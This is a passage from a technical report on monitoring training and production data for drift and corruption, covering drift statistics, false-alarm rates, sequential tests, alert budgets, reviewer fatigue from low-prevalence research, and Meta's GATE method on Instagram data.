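The Wasserstein distance, W, is the average distance that values would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. If everybody in the new data is five years older, W is five years. A few extreme values can change W a lot. If the only change is that one row in 1,000 records a salary of £30,000 in pence, as 3,000,000, W is £2,970, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, is at most 0.001. Because W has the same units as the column, no single threshold suits every column.

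Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare many columns at once. It uses a formula for the similarity of two rows to measure whether rows from the same dataset are more alike, on average, than rows from different datasets. It can detect a change in how columns combine, such as young people starting to have high incomes, even if the distributions of age and income each stay the same. Its result depends on the similarity formula. Shankar and colleagues compared several distance measures on Meta's data.

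### How chance alone sets off PSI

Suppose an analyst uses ten bins to compare a batch of n rows with a very large reference set, and the data hasn't drifted. Then n times the population stability index (PSI) roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins. That distribution has an average of 9, so the average PSI is about 9 ÷ n. In a batch of 100 rows, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.09, just under the usual threshold of 0.1.

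| Rows in batch | Average PSI with no drift | Chance of exceeding 0.1 | Chance of exceeding 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.18 | 83% | 35% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 35% | 2% |
| 200 | 0.045 | 2% | Below 0.01% |
| 500 | 0.018 | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |

At the 0.1 threshold, a team that checks one column in a batch of 100 rows each day would get a false alarm about every three days. With batches of 200 rows, it would get one about every eight weeks.

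The chi-squared approximation slightly underestimates the false alarm rate for small batches. Potgieter and colleagues simulated a million datasets for each of several sample sizes, with ten equal bins. With no drift, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of samples of 50 and 0.9% of samples of 100, compared with 19% and 0.3% under the approximation.

They also simulated a moderate shift, with a true PSI of 0.1. The measured PSI reached 0.25 in 55% of samples of 50 but only 0.03% of samples of 500. After the same shift, a bank with 50 borrowers would probably rebuild its model, while a bank with 500 almost certainly would not.

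A rare category can also trigger an alarm by itself. If it grows from 0.01% of rows to 2%, it adds about 0.105 to the PSI, enough to cross the lower threshold. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one such bin can dominate the index and set off false alarms. If a category appears in only one of the two datasets, the formula gives an infinite PSI, so software has to merge bins or replace the zero with a small number.

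### Why large samples flag harmless changes

A significance test such as the Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test adjusts for sample size, so its rate of chance alarms stays near the chosen level however many rows are tested. But with more rows, it detects smaller changes. With a very large reference set, the KS test at the 5% level raises an alarm when D, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, exceeds about 1.36 ÷ √n, where n is the number of new rows.

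| Rows in batch | Smallest gap that raises an alarm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 percentage points |
| 1 million | 0.14 percentage points |
| 100 million | 0.014 percentage points |

*A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of this effect. Half of the customers in a bank's original data were men, and in a new sample of 100,000 the share was 50.5%. The KS test gave a p-value of 0.15%, which would have raised an alarm at any usual significance level. Few bankers would care about that change, and its PSI is 0.0001, a thousandth of the usual threshold.

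Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend measuring the size of a change separately from the evidence that it happened. For one category, their effect size is:

effect size = |p − q| ÷ √(q × (1 − q))

A change from 50% to 50.5% has an effect size of 0.01. One proposal is to take a weighted average of the effect sizes across all categories and treat an average above 0.1 as important. Potgieter and colleagues instead ask the analyst to set a tolerance in advance, such as five percentage points in any category, and test whether the change exceeds it. Their test accounts for sample size, so it requires stronger evidence from a small batch.

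Both methods would remove many trivial alerts from large partitions, but neither measures whether a change affects the model. Even a small shift in the model's most important column may do harm.

### Testing a thousand columns every day

Suppose a team tests 1,000 independent columns each day at the 5% level, and nothing has changed:

1,000 × 0.05 = 50 false alarms a day

If the columns are related, the average is still 50, but the alarms bunch together on fewer days.

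A Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the tests, so each column must have a p-value below 0.05 ÷ 1,000, or 0.00005. The chance of any false alarm on a given day is then:

1 − (1 − 0.00005)^1,000 ≈ 4.9%

Correcting for the number of columns tested reduces false-alarm days to about one in 20, or 18 a year, but it also makes the test less sensitive. For a test based on the normal distribution, a column must be about 4.1 standard errors from its usual value to raise an alarm, up from 2.0 without the correction. If a real change moves a column by three standard errors on average, the uncorrected test detects it 85% of the time and the corrected test 15%.

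Controlling the false discovery rate is a compromise between these two. The false discovery rate is the average share of flags that are false, counted as zero when there are no flags. A team might set a limit of 10%. The usual method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, has three steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 1 × 0.10 ÷ 1,000, the next with 2 × 0.10 ÷ 1,000, and so on.
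3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, and flag that column and every column before it in the list.

If many columns have changed, the limit rises and the test becomes more sensitive. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 columns have drifted, each by three standard errors on average. The approximate results are:

| Method | Real changes flagged | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% level | 17 | 49 | 26% |
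| False discovery rate of 10% | 7 | 1 | 90% |
| Bonferroni, 5% level | 3 | 0.05 | 98% |

On a day when nothing has drifted, every flag is false, and the 10% limit guarantees only that such a day has at most a 10% chance of producing any. If drift is rare, most of the days with an alert could still be false-alarm days, so the limit doesn't ensure that nine alerts in ten will be real over a year. The standard guarantee also assumes the tests are independent or related in certain ways, while Bonferroni works for any relation between them.

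### Five detectors over 30 days

Researchers seldom measure how monitors perform in real use. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool. It found that 45 had no formal evaluation and only nine evaluated monitoring in live production.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (July 2026), Singh simulated daily monitoring with Adult Income, a public dataset with about 30,000 usable rows and 14 columns. For each of 30 days, Singh drew a random batch from the same data that served as the reference. Nothing had drifted, so every alarm was false. The batches ranged from 50 to 500 rows, and Singh repeated each test with five random seeds.

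Three of the detectors were PSI with ten bins and a threshold of 0.2, the KS test at the 5% level, and MMD at the 5% level. Least-squares density difference (LSDD) estimates how far apart two distributions are by summing the squared difference between their densities over all values. Adversarial validation trains a classifier to tell new rows from reference rows. Here it raised an alarm if the classifier's AUROC reached 0.6, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

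Singh then gradually raised the ages of people in the new data over ten days, by up to 5, 10, 15 or 20 years. The last two columns of the table give the share of those days on which each detector raised an alarm.

| Detector | False-alarm days in 30: batches of 50 | Batches of 100 | Batches of 200 | Batches of 500 | Detection, 5-year shift | Detection, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
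| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 40% | 84% |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 8% | 74% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0% | 46% |

PSI worked well with large batches but was useless with small ones. MMD raised few false alarms but never detected the change in age, which Singh attributes to its default settings. The KS test best balanced detection against false alarms. With batches of 200, it raised false alarms on 0.7% of days, compared with 5.3% for PSI. If the larger shift were present on 1% of days, the odds formula would give a precision of about 58% for KS and 14% for PSI. The KS estimate is uncertain because it rests on one day with a false alarm out of 150.

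Some of Singh's false-alarm counts are much higher than the chi-squared formula predicts. The formula gives each column a 2% chance of exceeding a PSI of 0.2 in a batch of 100. If an alarm on any of 14 independent columns counted, that would produce about seven false-alarm days in 30, but Singh reports 29. For batches of 150, the formula predicts about 0.2 days and Singh reports 12.2. Rare categories could explain part of the difference, because nearly empty bins inflate the PSI.

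The KS counts, by contrast, look too low. Even one exact test a day at the 5% level should give false alarms on an average of 1.5 days in 30, and 14 independent tests a day should give them on about 15.

Singh concludes that a Bonferroni correction substantially reduces false alarms, but the detailed results show exactly the same number with and without the correction, for all three detectors and every batch size. The software could have applied a correction in both cases, which would also help explain the low KS counts. The corrected significance level is also wrongly given as 0.007, when 0.05 ÷ 14 is about 0.0036. The study is reasonable evidence that PSI needs larger batches, but it doesn't show how much a correction helps in practice.

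### Adding up evidence over time

A test that looks at each day separately forgets yesterday's evidence. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total of small deviations. Let x be today's deviation from normal, measured in standard deviations:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + x − k)

The monitor raises an alarm when the total exceeds a limit h. Each day it subtracts the allowance k, which pulls the total back towards zero on ordinary days. With k at 0.5, deviations of 1.2, 0.9 and 1.6 on three successive days bring the total to 0.7, then 1.1, then 2.2. None of these days is unusual by itself, but a few more like them would trigger an alarm.

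Engineers describe a drift detector by its average run length, the expected time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. A daily test at the 5% level has an average run length of 20 days. For independent, normally distributed data, a CUSUM that watches for increases with k = 0.5 and h = 5 has an average run length of about 930 days, and it detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation in about ten days. A test that used only each day's data and had the same average run length would take about 52 days to detect that rise. But a team that ran this CUSUM on 1,000 columns would still receive about one false alarm a day.

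Some newer tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the team looks. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The monitor starts with £1 and stakes all of it on each new batch, at odds that give no expected profit if the claim is true. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) gives the general rule. If e is the factor by which each bet multiplies the money, and its expected value is at most 1 when nothing has changed, then:

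M = e₁ × e₂ × e₃ × …

probability that M ever reaches 1 ÷ α ≤ α

If the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 5%, however long it runs. One possible rule starts M at 1 and multiplies it each day by e = 0.5 ÷ √p, where p is that day's p-value. Three days with p-values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.0625 give factors of 2.5, 5 and 2, which bring M to 25, so the alarm sounds on the third day. An ordinary day with a p-value of 0.64 would multiply M by 0.625 and weaken the evidence.

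These tests can greatly reduce false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of drift in systems that use one language model to grade another, compared one such test with a rolling z-test, which it calls the industry default. On streams with no drift, the z-test raised false alarms 75% of the time on one dataset and 67% on the other, compared with 3% for the newer test. The newer test still detected 83% to 100% of real changes.

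The guarantee depends on assumptions about the data, and many versions require the observations to be exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely. Han and Qu (2026), in *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, used such a monitor to decide when a program should adjust its forecasts. On synthetic data that met this assumption, the monitor raised an alarm in at most one of 60 runs. On five real datasets, it raised alarms in all 135 runs, although the guarantee would allow alarms in only about seven if the data were exchangeable.

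When Han and Qu fed drift-free synthetic data through the complete forecasting program, the monitor raised alarms in all 60 runs, so the program's scores must have broken the assumption even without drift. Some of the alarms on real data may still have reflected genuine changes. The automatic response to the alarms also made forecasts worse, raising one model's final average squared error from 0.36 to at least 2.6 during one disturbance in the weather data.

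Daily training data are seldom exchangeable, because Saturdays tend to resemble other Saturdays more than Mondays. Han and Qu recommend testing the monitor, exactly as the team will use it, on data with no drift and reporting how often it raises an alarm.

### Alerting only when the model gets worse

Better statistics reduce chance alarms but do nothing about real changes that are harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose monitoring the model's error instead of its inputs. The team chooses how much extra error it will tolerate, and the monitor raises an alarm when:

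lower bound on current error > upper bound on original error + tolerance

The lower bound on the current error stays valid under continuous monitoring. Suppose a model had an error rate of 10% on 1,000 test rows, which gives an upper bound of 12.5% on its original error. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the monitor raises an alarm only when the lower bound on the current error exceeds 17.5%.

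Podkopaev and Ramdas tested this on a model that reads handwritten digits, tolerating a rise in error of up to ten percentage points. They blurred some images, drew zigzags across others and moved the digits in a third set. Moving the digits was the only change that consistently raised the error enough for an alarm, although it looks like the mildest change to a person. With photographs of objects, only the heaviest of three levels of fog was consistently harmful. A detector that monitors the inputs could have flagged all of these changes.

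The method can be slow to detect trouble that starts late, because when conditions vary it tracks the average error since monitoring began. After 1,000 batches at 10% error, a jump to 20% would take another 1,000 batches to raise the average to 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every time step and raising an alarm when any of them does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of δ, the average time before a false alarm is at least 1 ÷ δ steps. A δ of 5% guarantees an average of only 20 steps, so a team would need a much smaller one. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another method for detecting a change partway through monitoring, and its expected delay is shorter when the harm is greater.

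All these methods need labels, which are the actual outcomes the model is meant to predict. A film service learns quickly whether somebody clicked, but a bank may wait 12 months to learn whether a borrower defaulted. Du Pisanie and colleagues say that banks monitor their models' inputs in the meantime because of this delay.

A team with only a few true labels can add estimated ones. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to label the remaining data and then correct for its mistakes:

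estimated error = error on the estimated labels + (true error − estimated error on the rows with true labels)

For example, the estimated labels might give an error of 12% overall, but 11% on the rows with true labels, where the real error is 15%. Adding the 4-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 16%. In an image test with one true label and 15 unlabelled images per step, the error passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 760, a modest gain over the method with only true labels, which raised one at about step 800. A method with no true labels raised no alarm during the test. The settings allowed a false-alarm probability of up to 25%.

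Monitoring a model's errors doesn't prevent chance alarms unless the test also controls for repeated checks. In simulations from Oda's *What Changed?* (2026), a common error-based detector called DDM, run at its default settings, raised an alarm in 80% of runs where nothing changed.

Oda also measured how much retraining after an alarm improves accuracy. Retraining raised accuracy from 60% to 86% in one simulation where the relation between inputs and outcomes had changed (concept drift), but when only the inputs had changed (feature drift), it used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%. Oda's detector compares both the inputs and their relation to the outcomes, and it identified the type of drift correctly in every simulated run, though there were only ten runs of each type. The detector needs labels to find concept drift, and a delay of 1,000 samples in the labels delayed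 the alarm by the same amount.

Like the routine model tests described earlier, an error-based monitor can also give misleading results when outcomes are corrupted, and it may miss a backdoor that doesn't affect the errors it measures.

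## How many alerts can people investigate before they stop responding?

A team can calculate how many alerts it has time to investigate. That number is an upper limit, because people miss more true cases when most of what they examine is harmless. If nearly every alert is false, they may stop opening alerts.

### The alert budget

An alert budget is the number of alerts a team can investigate properly in a given time. Suppose each alert takes five minutes and a reviewer spends six hours a day on alerts:

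6 × 60 ÷ 5 = 72 alerts a day for one reviewer

3 × 72 = 216 alerts a day for three reviewers

If the three reviewers work on a crawl that brings in 10 million new documents a day, nearly all of them normal, the false-positive rate must stay below:

216 ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 2 in 100,000

The general rule is:

highest tolerable false-positive rate ≈ alert budget ÷ number of units checked

| What the monitor checks | Units a day | Alerts a day the team can handle | Highest false-positive rate |
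|---|---|---|---|
| Crawled documents, three reviewers | 10 million | 216 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Crawled documents, one reviewer | 10 million | 72 | 7 in 1 million |
| Fine-tuning examples, one reviewer | 10,000 | 72 | 7 in 1,000 |
| Columns in a daily partition, one on-call engineer | 1,000 | 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

The last row assumes that the engineer has other work and needs much longer than five minutes to trace a fault through a pipeline.

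The example detector from earlier sections, which wrongly flags one normal document in 1,000, would raise 10,000 false alerts a day on this crawl. Investigating them would take 139 reviewers.

The general rule leaves out the time that true alerts take. If one document in a million is poisoned, the crawl brings in ten poisoned documents a day, and a detector with 90% recall flags nine of them. At five minutes each, they barely affect the limit. But a reviewer who finds poison will probably want to trace its source and look for related documents. If that takes an hour per alert, the nine true alerts use 540 of the team's 1,080 minutes. The rest is enough for 108 false alerts, which halves the highest tolerable rate to about 1 in 100,000.

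The number of alerts also varies from day to day. Even if alerts arrive independently, a monitor that averages 216 a day will exceed the team's daily limit of 216 on nearly half of all days, and a backlog will build up. An average of 190 would keep the total within that limit on about 97% of days. Real alerts often arrive together, as when one broken log affects hundreds of columns, so a team needs more spare time than an average of 190 would leave.

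A team that checks a fixed corpus once can spread the work out. In 20 working days, three reviewers could investigate 4,320 alerts. For the 260-million-document corpus discussed earlier, that allows a false-positive rate of slightly under 2 in 100,000.

Even a monitor that stays within the alert budget may produce mostly false alerts. If the three reviewers receive 216 alerts a day from the crawl and nine are true, the precision is about 4%. Each reviewer then has to recognise three poisoned documents a day among 69 harmless ones.

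### People often miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied a similar problem in visual search experiments, where people look at a series of images and decide whether each contains a target, such as a letter T among Ls or a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. The researchers control how many of the images contain a target.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an early experiment of this kind, which Wolfe and colleagues ran in 2005. When they reduced the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that in later experiments, untrained people missed at least 40% of targets when at most one image in ten contained one.

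Professionals make the same mistake. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found this effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff, and others that found drivers were less likely to notice road hazards when hazards were rare.

The relevant share for someone reviewing alerts is the monitor's precision (4% in the crawl example), not the base rate.

A reviewer's misses add to the monitor's own. If the monitor flags 90% of the poisoned documents and the reviewers recognise 70% of those:

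0.90 × 0.70 = 63% of the poison found

If the reviewers recognised 93%, as people did in the 2005 experiment when half of the images contained a target, the team would find 84%. If document reviewers behave like the people in these experiments, a more precise monitor would save time and make reviewers less likely to dismiss a true alert.

### Why people miss them

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out whether people become worse at telling targets from other things when targets are rare, or only more reluctant to report them. Each comparison tested people when targets were rare (1% to 30% of trials) and when they were common (40% to 60%).

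Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well a person distinguishes targets from everything else. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A reviewer who recognises 93% of poisoned documents and wrongly reports 7% of harmless ones has a d′ of about 2.95 and a c of 0. If the reviewer becomes more cautious about reporting and c rises to 0.95 while d′ stays the same, the hit rate falls to 70% and the false-alarm rate to 0.8%.

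This change can make the reviewer more accurate overall. If 1% of the documents are poisoned, it cuts the share of wrong decisions from 7% to about 1%, because nearly all the documents are harmless. The change is bad only if missing a poisoned document is much worse than wrongly reporting a harmless one, as it would be for a team looking for an attack.

Caruso and colleagues found in the experiments that the criterion was 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% confidence interval about 1.5 to 2.1), while sensitivity did not change reliably. The criterion shifted more when the difference in target frequency was larger. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

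The average may be too high. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, which can happen when journals favour striking results. The researchers also had to leave out more than half of the eligible comparisons because they lacked the necessary data.

Lapses of attention may also matter. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If the same is true of document review, six hours a day may be too long even at a comfortable pace.

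### Do these results apply to reviewing documents?

Older research on vigilance tested whether people notice brief signals, such as a sound that soon stops. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that in medical screening, the image stays in view until the expert moves on. A flagged document also stays on the screen, so a reviewer who misses poison has usually had the chance to see it.

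Most of the low-prevalence conditions that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of trials, similar to the crawl example, where 4% of alerts are true. Few experiments went below 1%, so they provide little evidence about monitors with fewer than one true alert in 100.

But recognising a weapon in a picture is different from judging whether somebody planted a false medical claim. An experimenter knows which images contain a target, while a team may never learn whether a document was poisoned. In the experiments that Caruso and colleagues combined, the criterion rose by about one standard deviation more when people learned after every trial whether they were right. In a test with road hazards and another with blood cells, the criterion rose only with feedback.

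A reviewer who dismisses a poisoned document will seldom learn of the mistake, so the laboratory results may overstate how many misses to expect. A reviewer who rarely sees real poison might even start to report documents that are merely odd. In some experiments where people sorted items one at a time without feedback, they broadened a category as its members became rarer. Caruso and colleagues note that this broadening has not appeared reliably in visual search, so it is only a possibility for document review.

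Changing how people search has had limited success in reducing misses. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven such changes, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was inserting short bursts of trials with frequent targets and giving feedback during them, but this also increased false alarms.

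*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested catch trials, which are cases with a known target inserted among the real ones, and found that they did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. But if two people check every alert, a data team with three reviewers can handle only 108 alerts a day, and the highest false-positive rate it can tolerate from the monitor falls by half.

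### Engineers who ignore alerts

People in these experiments had to respond to every image, but engineers can ignore an alert or turn it off, as those at Meta did with the completeness rule.

*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an interview study of engineers who run machine-learning systems, found that false alerts were the difficulty they discussed most often. It counts an alert as false if the model is still performing adequately, which is close to the standard Shankar and colleagues use for corrupted partitions. Many of the engineers had set alerts on every input and output column.

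One engineer ignored most alerts and estimated that 90% needed no immediate action. They could remember only one alert in years that was critical enough to get people out of bed. Another engineer described a tool that tracks how engineers respond to alerts, and gave the example of an alert that had fired about 1,000 times and been ignored 45% of the time.

The problem was worst during on-call shifts, when one engineer was responsible for the pipelines for 7 or 14 days. At one company, new staff found the number of false alerts so alarming that each shift had a second engineer who watched and asked questions. Engineers needed time to learn which alerts to ignore, and a team loses that skill when experienced staff leave.

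None of the engineers said their company had found settings that caught real problems without too many false alerts. The interviews are good evidence that fatigue occurs, but they rely on memory and don't give the number of alerts per shift, so they can't show whether people gave up at ten alerts a day or at 100.

False alerts can also do harm even when nobody reads them. If a check rejects an input, the system may have to use an older or simpler model for that prediction. Two of the engineers said that too many false alerts could therefore lower overall accuracy.

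### Other reasons to abandon a monitor

People also stop using monitors that are slow or awkward. *On the experiences of adopting automated data validation* describes how Lwakatare, Rånge and colleagues (2021) helped a telecommunications company build a tool that checks training data. The company trains a model on data from returned equipment to predict whether each item has a hardware fault, a software fault or no fault.

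One paper cites earlier work at LinkedIn, which found that most engineering teams ignore validation tools that fail to meet certain requirements. For example, a team may bypass a check that takes so long that the team's data become stale. The finding is about whole tools, and doesn't show that the teams had received too many false alerts.

The company's own staff had similar concerns. Lwakatare and colleagues collected feedback from five of them, including data scientists, a software developer and a manager. One data scientist warned that colleagues might return to improvised checks if the tool was hard to maintain or extend. The developer worried that a slow tool would hold up every delivery of data.

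Their tool did avoid sending a separate alert for every affected column. One batch shared 620 columns with another and had 257 that the other lacked. The tool reported those 257 as a single total. At five minutes each, separate alerts would have taken one reviewer about three and a half days.

### Public-health reviewers who gave up on alerts

The most detailed case comes from Delphi, a Carnegie Mellon University group that collects public-health data such as counts of infections, hospital admissions and deaths. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes how Delphi's reviewers check up to 5 million data points a day for disease outbreaks and reporting errors. The search for reporting errors closely resembles a search for corrupted training data.

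The group first tried alerts based on z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value is from its recent average. The method produced tens of thousands of alerts a day for about three reviewers. Reviewing even 20,000 alerts a day at five minutes each would take nearly 280 people.

Grouping the alerts didn't solve the problem. The team usually grouped them by type of data, such as deaths or hospital admissions, but this hid important events, and nobody could tell in advance which grouping would be most useful.

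The reviewers abandoned the alerts and inspected the data by hand for 120 weeks, often choosing where to look based on intuition or the news. They typically found only one or two events per session and missed important ones, especially in smaller regions and in data types that the software didn't display first.

Joshi and colleagues identify two reasons the alerts failed, apart from their number. The system treated slight and extreme threshold breaches alike, so reviewers didn't know where to start. And when the alerts they opened were uninteresting, reviewers couldn't tell whether the day was quiet or the thresholds were badly set.

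The group replaced the thresholds with a ranking. The new system scores each data point by how far it departs from what the reviewers expect, then lists the most unusual first. A reviewer works down the list until the remaining rows no longer seem worth checking. Reviewers don't have to clear a fixed number of alerts or spend a set amount of time on the list.

The researchers evaluated the system over three months and registered their measures in advance. They added filters, then maps and summaries, then a display of how scores had changed over time. Reviewers recorded up to 49 events in a session. They recorded events 54 times as fast as by hand, and about five times as fast as with an earlier ranked list that had only a basic display. These ratios imply that ranking alone made reviewers roughly ten times as fast, and that the better display accounted for the rest.

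The figure of 54 compares ranking with manual inspection, which had already replaced the alerts, so it doesn't measure how much ranking improves on alerts. Only two or three reviewers took part, and the group that built the system also tested it. The reviewers may have become faster partly through practice, since they tried each new feature in turn.

Speed is also weak evidence of recall. Nobody had a complete list of the events in the data, so the researchers couldn't calculate what share the reviewers missed. Reviewers never had to correct a recorded event during the test, whereas they made at least three corrections over a similar period with the earlier ranked list. The researchers also rechecked the broader patterns reviewers had reported, such as repeated rises in respiratory illness across several counties in Puerto Rico, and confirmed that these matched notable public-health events.

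A team that monitors training data could keep the work within its budget by ranking the documents and reviewing only the top 216, however many the monitor would have flagged. But reviewers would still have 216 documents to read if the corpus were clean, and they would miss a poisoned document that ranked 10,000th.

### Is there a safe number of alerts per day?

The conventional budget of 72 alerts a day is based on an assumed five minutes per alert and six hours of work, rather than on observations of when reviewers begin to make mistakes. Erbacher's figure of 12 alerts an hour for a network security analyst is the same pace, and it also describes only how much work a person can get through.

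To measure the limit, researchers could give reviewers different numbers of alerts, vary the share of false ones, and record how many true alerts the reviewers caught. The engineers' interviews, the telecommunications project and the public-health study did not do this, and none involved poisoned training data, so they don't establish how many alerts a training-data monitor can safely send.

The wider literature on monitoring deployed models has concentrated on other questions. Naveed and colleagues found that 15 of their 94 sources reported poor alerts or badly set thresholds as a problem, and 19 offered ways to address it, such as thresholds that adapt to the data. Naveed and colleagues still list alert fatigue as unsolved. More sources mentioned difficulty tracing a fault to its cause (31) or gaps in skills and organisation (30), but these counts measure how often a problem comes up, not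 how serious it is.

Only two of the sources reported a user study. Most of the others that evaluated a monitor tested its technical performance, such as how accurately or quickly it detected problems. Naveed and colleagues also found that software usually sends alerts automatically, while people still do much of the investigation by hand. A team can therefore add thousands of alerts with little extra computing and without adding anyone to read them.

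The public-health reviewers gave up when alerts reached about 100 times a budget of 216 a day, which leaves a wide range in which fatigue could begin. Axelsson expects that most people wouldn't tolerate even half of their alarms being false, which would set a much stricter limit than the time available for review. With nine true alerts a day, the three reviewers could receive only nine false ones.

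## How have production teams cut false alerts?

Production teams have cut false alerts by grouping related alerts, suppressing those that fire constantly, ranking the rest, and adding up evidence about one source before alerting anyone. These methods all reduce the number of alerts, but some also hide true ones. The main evidence from training data comes from Meta and concerns corruption. Two 2026 studies tested similar techniques on cloud services and computer networks, so they are only indirect evidence about training data.

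### Why the first alerts at Meta failed

The completeness rule that Meta's engineers silenced usually had the same limit, a fall of 30%, for every column. Shankar and colleagues found that the best limit varied greatly between datasets, and engineers spent several months adjusting it. Setting a separate limit for each column wasn't practical, partly because staff turnover often left engineers responsible for columns they hadn't created.

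Many of those columns measured nearly the same thing. A dataset might have separate columns for whether somebody watched a video for one, two and five seconds, so one broken log could set off an alert for each column.

Other false alerts came from calendar effects. A monitor that compares Monday with Sunday can flag an ordinary weekday-weekend difference as a fault. Shopping days such as Black Friday can also raise click rates briefly even when nothing is broken.

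### How GATE scores a day's data

Shankar and colleagues designed a method called GATE to deal with these problems. It has six steps:

1. Summarise the day's partition. For each column, GATE calculates the completeness, mean, standard deviation, number of different values, share of rows with the most common value, and Wasserstein distance from the previous day.
2. Group the columns. Using about a month of past summaries, GATE puts columns whose statistics rise and fall together into the same cluster.
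3. Convert each statistic into a z-score: z = (today's value − seven-day average) ÷ seven-day standard deviation.
4. Ignore the signs of the z-scores and average them within each cluster. If there are v clusters, the day is now a list of 6 × v numbers.
5. Measure how far this list is from those of the most similar earlier days, leaving out days known to be corrupted. If the average distance exceeds a threshold, raise an alert.
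6. Show the engineer the most abnormal clusters and the columns in them.

GATE clusters the summaries rather than petabytes of raw data. Scoring a day's data takes about five seconds, or 50 seconds if GATE also recomputes the clusters.

The averaging in step 4 removes many false alerts. Suppose a cluster has 50 columns, and one of them has a z-score of 15 while the others average 0.8:

(15 + 49 × 0.8) ÷ 50 ≈ 1.1

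GATE averages the z-scores in a cluster, so one odd column hardly changes the cluster's score. If a broken log gives all 50 columns in the cluster a z-score of 15, the average is 15. But GATE could miss a fault in one column that the model relies on heavily, which is a real risk because Shankar and colleagues say that an engineering bug typically breaks a single column.

Step 5 helps with holidays. Suppose each day is described by two numbers. Ordinary days are at (1, 1), and last month's holiday, which did not harm the model, was at (4, 1). A new holiday at (4.2, 1) is 3.2 away from the ordinary days but only 0.2 away from the earlier holiday. If GATE averages the distances to the two nearest days, the new holiday scores 1.7. Without the earlier holiday, it would score 3.2.

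The seven-day window in step 3 makes the start of a fault much easier to detect than its continuation. Suppose completeness is normally 98%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a fault reduces it to 60%. The z-score on the first day is −76. On the second day, the window includes one broken day, which lowers the average to 92.6% and raises the standard deviation to 13.3 points. The z-score is then only about −2.4, so an engineer who ignores the first alert may not get another.

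Step 6 is optional, but engineers wanted to know why an alert had fired. Shankar and colleagues point out that an alert with only a cluster number would be no use to them. In one case, a model's performance had fallen and nobody had found the cause after several days. The model had more than 10,000 columns, most of which had at least one abnormal statistic. Many of the columns in GATE's most abnormal cluster had audio-related names, which showed the engineers that they were looking for a sound bug.

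### The test on Instagram data

Shankar and colleagues tested GATE on two Instagram datasets from the summer of 2022. Both datasets supplied input to models that predict whether someone will click on a recommended post or video. Each had about 30 daily partitions and at least 20,000 columns.

A day counted as a failure if the model's loss rose too far, its predicted probabilities no longer matched what people did, or the click rate fell sharply. The researchers set these limits at three levels of severity, and an engineer checked that the failures were real problems.

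| Severity of failure counted | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Mild or worse | 33% of days | 59% of days |
| Moderate or worse | 23% | 47% |
| Severe | 17% | 44% |

Their main measure was precision at 90% recall. If there are ten failures and the monitor has to raise 15 alerts to catch nine of them, its precision at 90% recall is 60%.

The baseline was an earlier method that also compares each day's summary with those of past days, but doesn't group columns. GATE's precision was 2.9 times the baseline's in the first dataset and 1.3 times in the second, an average of 2.1. GATE had the highest precision at every level in both datasets, although a test based on the Wasserstein distance equalled it twice.

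The smaller gain in the second dataset doesn't necessarily mean that GATE worked less well there. Failures occurred on 44% to 59% of days in that dataset, so a monitor that raised an alert every day would catch every failure with 44% to 59% precision. Even a perfect monitor could be only 1.7 to 2.3 times as precise.

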